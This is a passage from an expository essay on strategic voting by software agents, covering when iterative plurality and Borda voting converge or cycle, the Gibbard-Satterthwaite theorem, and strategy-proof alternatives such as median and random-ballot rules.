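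- the voters have equal weight and change their votes one at a time;
- each change is a best reply, which here means a vote for the best candidate that this one vote can make the winner;
- a fixed order of candidates decides ties.

If everyone starts with a sincere vote, the number of vote changes is at most the number of voters times the number of candidates. Each change moves a vote from a losing candidate to one who then wins. The losing candidate now has fewer votes and needs at least as many as before to win, so no single voter can make that candidate win by switching, and nobody switches back. Each voter can therefore leave each candidate only once.

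Voting may never settle unless voters take turns changing their votes. Suppose candidate C has two loyal supporters, Voter 1 prefers A, then B, then C, and Voter 2 prefers B, then A, then C. Ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. If everyone votes sincerely, C wins with two votes. If only Voter 1 switches, B ties with C and wins, and neither voter can do better by changing again. But if both voters switch at once, they swap candidates and C still wins. They can swap back in the next round and continue this way forever.

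The first voter to switch gives up their favourite, so an agent that looks ahead has a reason to wait. If Voter 2's agent could prove that it couldn't change its ballot, Voter 1's best reply would be to vote for B. If both agents made their ballots impossible to change, C would win. This contest doesn't arise in the proof of convergence because the proof assumes that voters never look beyond their next vote.

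Meir, Polukarov and colleagues' *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016) shows that voting can settle even if voters don't choose their best available reply, as long as they always move to a candidate who becomes the winner. But if chance decides ties, the process can cycle even when voters take turns. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that voters who are unsure of the exact tally can also settle, if they switch only when doing so would help them in at least one result close to the poll and hurt them in none.

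Software agents that all read the same published tally may well respond at the same moment. *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) analyses plurality voting in which all voters respond simultaneously. Each voter assumes that any other ballot may change with some tiny probability, and picks the vote that does best in the most likely situations where a single vote would change the result. If voters start by voting sincerely and the runner-up is at least four votes ahead of every candidate below, then after one round of changes everyone votes for whichever of the two leaders they prefer and has no reason to change again.

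Problems arise only when the first poll is nearly tied. With random preferences, the chance of a near tie among $N$ voters is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so this matters most in small groups. Weigel and colleagues construct a case with 21 voters and three candidates in which the tally repeats every three rounds and the full set of ballots repeats every six. In some of their other cycles the winner alternates, so the result would depend on when the voting stopped.

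Borda voting may never settle, even if voters take turns. Lev and Rosenschein (2012), in *Convergence of Iterative Voting*, prove that this can happen under any way of breaking ties. Their example has two voters. Voter 1's true ranking is A, B, C, D and Voter 2's is C, D, B, A:

| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | C |
| B, A, D, C | C, D, B, A | B |
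| B, A, D, C | D, C, A, B | D |
| A, B, C, D | D, C, A, B | A |

Each line differs from the one before by one voter's ballot, and that voter prefers the new winner. After the last line, Voter 2 returns to its sincere ballot and the cycle starts again. The three-agent Borda election does settle if the agents take turns. Agent 1 casts a false ballot, Agent 2 replies with another, and B, the sincere winner, wins 6 to 5. No agent can then get a result it prefers by changing its own ballot.

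Even when voting settles, the result may be bad. If every member of a committee votes for the candidate they all like least, no single member can change the result, so this is an equilibrium, like the one in which Whiff and Poof both hold back.

### Which protections last

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem is about voting rules, so it applies fully to learned agents. Under any rule that meets the four conditions, some combination of objectives gives one of the agents a reason to misreport. The protections that made this tolerable in practice depend more on the voters.

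One possible protection against misreporting is the difficulty of calculating a profitable misreport. Under Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes the candidates with below-average Borda scores, working out whether a voter can elect a particular candidate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case as the number of candidates grows. Holliday and colleagues' networks still learned to profit from manipulating it in two of their three kinds of elections. Worst-case difficulty does little to protect a committee choosing among five or six options. With five, a short program can test all 120 rankings, and current language models can write such a program. Large numbers of candidates may offer more protection. The networks earned a smaller share of the possible profit as the number of candidates increased from three to six, but a better network might close that gap.

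Agents' ignorance of each other's votes is also weak protection against misreporting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) compares relying on it to securing a computer system by hiding how it works, since designers often can't guarantee that secrecy. Votes may be easier to predict when the voters are learned agents. If a rival's agent runs on a publicly available model, anyone can give a copy of that model the agent's likely instructions and see how it votes.

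A designer can also drop one of the theorem's conditions and look for a *strategy-proof* rule, under which no voter ever gains by misreporting.

The first possibility is to restrict preferences. Suppose three agents must set a shared budget, and their ideal figures are $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. If the rule takes the average of the reports, sincere reports give $30,000, but the third agent can raise the result to $60,000 by reporting $150,000. If the rule takes the median, the result is $20,000. The third agent can't change this by exaggerating, and reporting less than $20,000 would only move the result further from its ideal.

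This works only if the options lie on a single scale and each agent always prefers a result closer to its ideal. Suppose the third agent wants a complete project for $60,000 but would rather spend as little as possible than pay for part of one. It then gains by reporting zero, which lowers the median to $10,000. Choices among contracts or suppliers rarely lie on one scale.

The second possibility is to use chance. In the late 1970s Gibbard showed that any strategy-proof rule that uses rankings and may draw lots is a lottery among simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ballot alone or can elect only two of the options. In the simplest case, the organiser draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. In the Borda example, A would win one time in three and B two times in three, and no agent could improve its prospects by lying.

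The drawback is that a small minority sometimes decides for everyone, and a compromise that all voters rank second can never win. The organiser could instead draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This method is also strategy-proof, but one time in six the draw would be C against D, and the agents would get C even though they all prefer both A and B. Voters also have to trust that the draw is random.

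Agents cannot gain by lying under a strategy-proof rule, so they only have to verify the rule, not one another's sincerity. But they may misreport anyway. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that participants do not necessarily recognise, trust or follow the truthful strategy, and that people in laboratory experiments have sometimes misreported under strategy-proof rules. An agent whose training rewarded misreporting under other rules might continue to misreport under a strategy-proof one.

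Strategy-proofness also guarantees only that a voter acting alone can't gain by misreporting. An owner who enters ten agents instead of one gets ten chances in a random draw and may also be able to shift a median. To prevent this, the organiser has to know who owns each agent, even if it no longer needs to know the agents' preferences.
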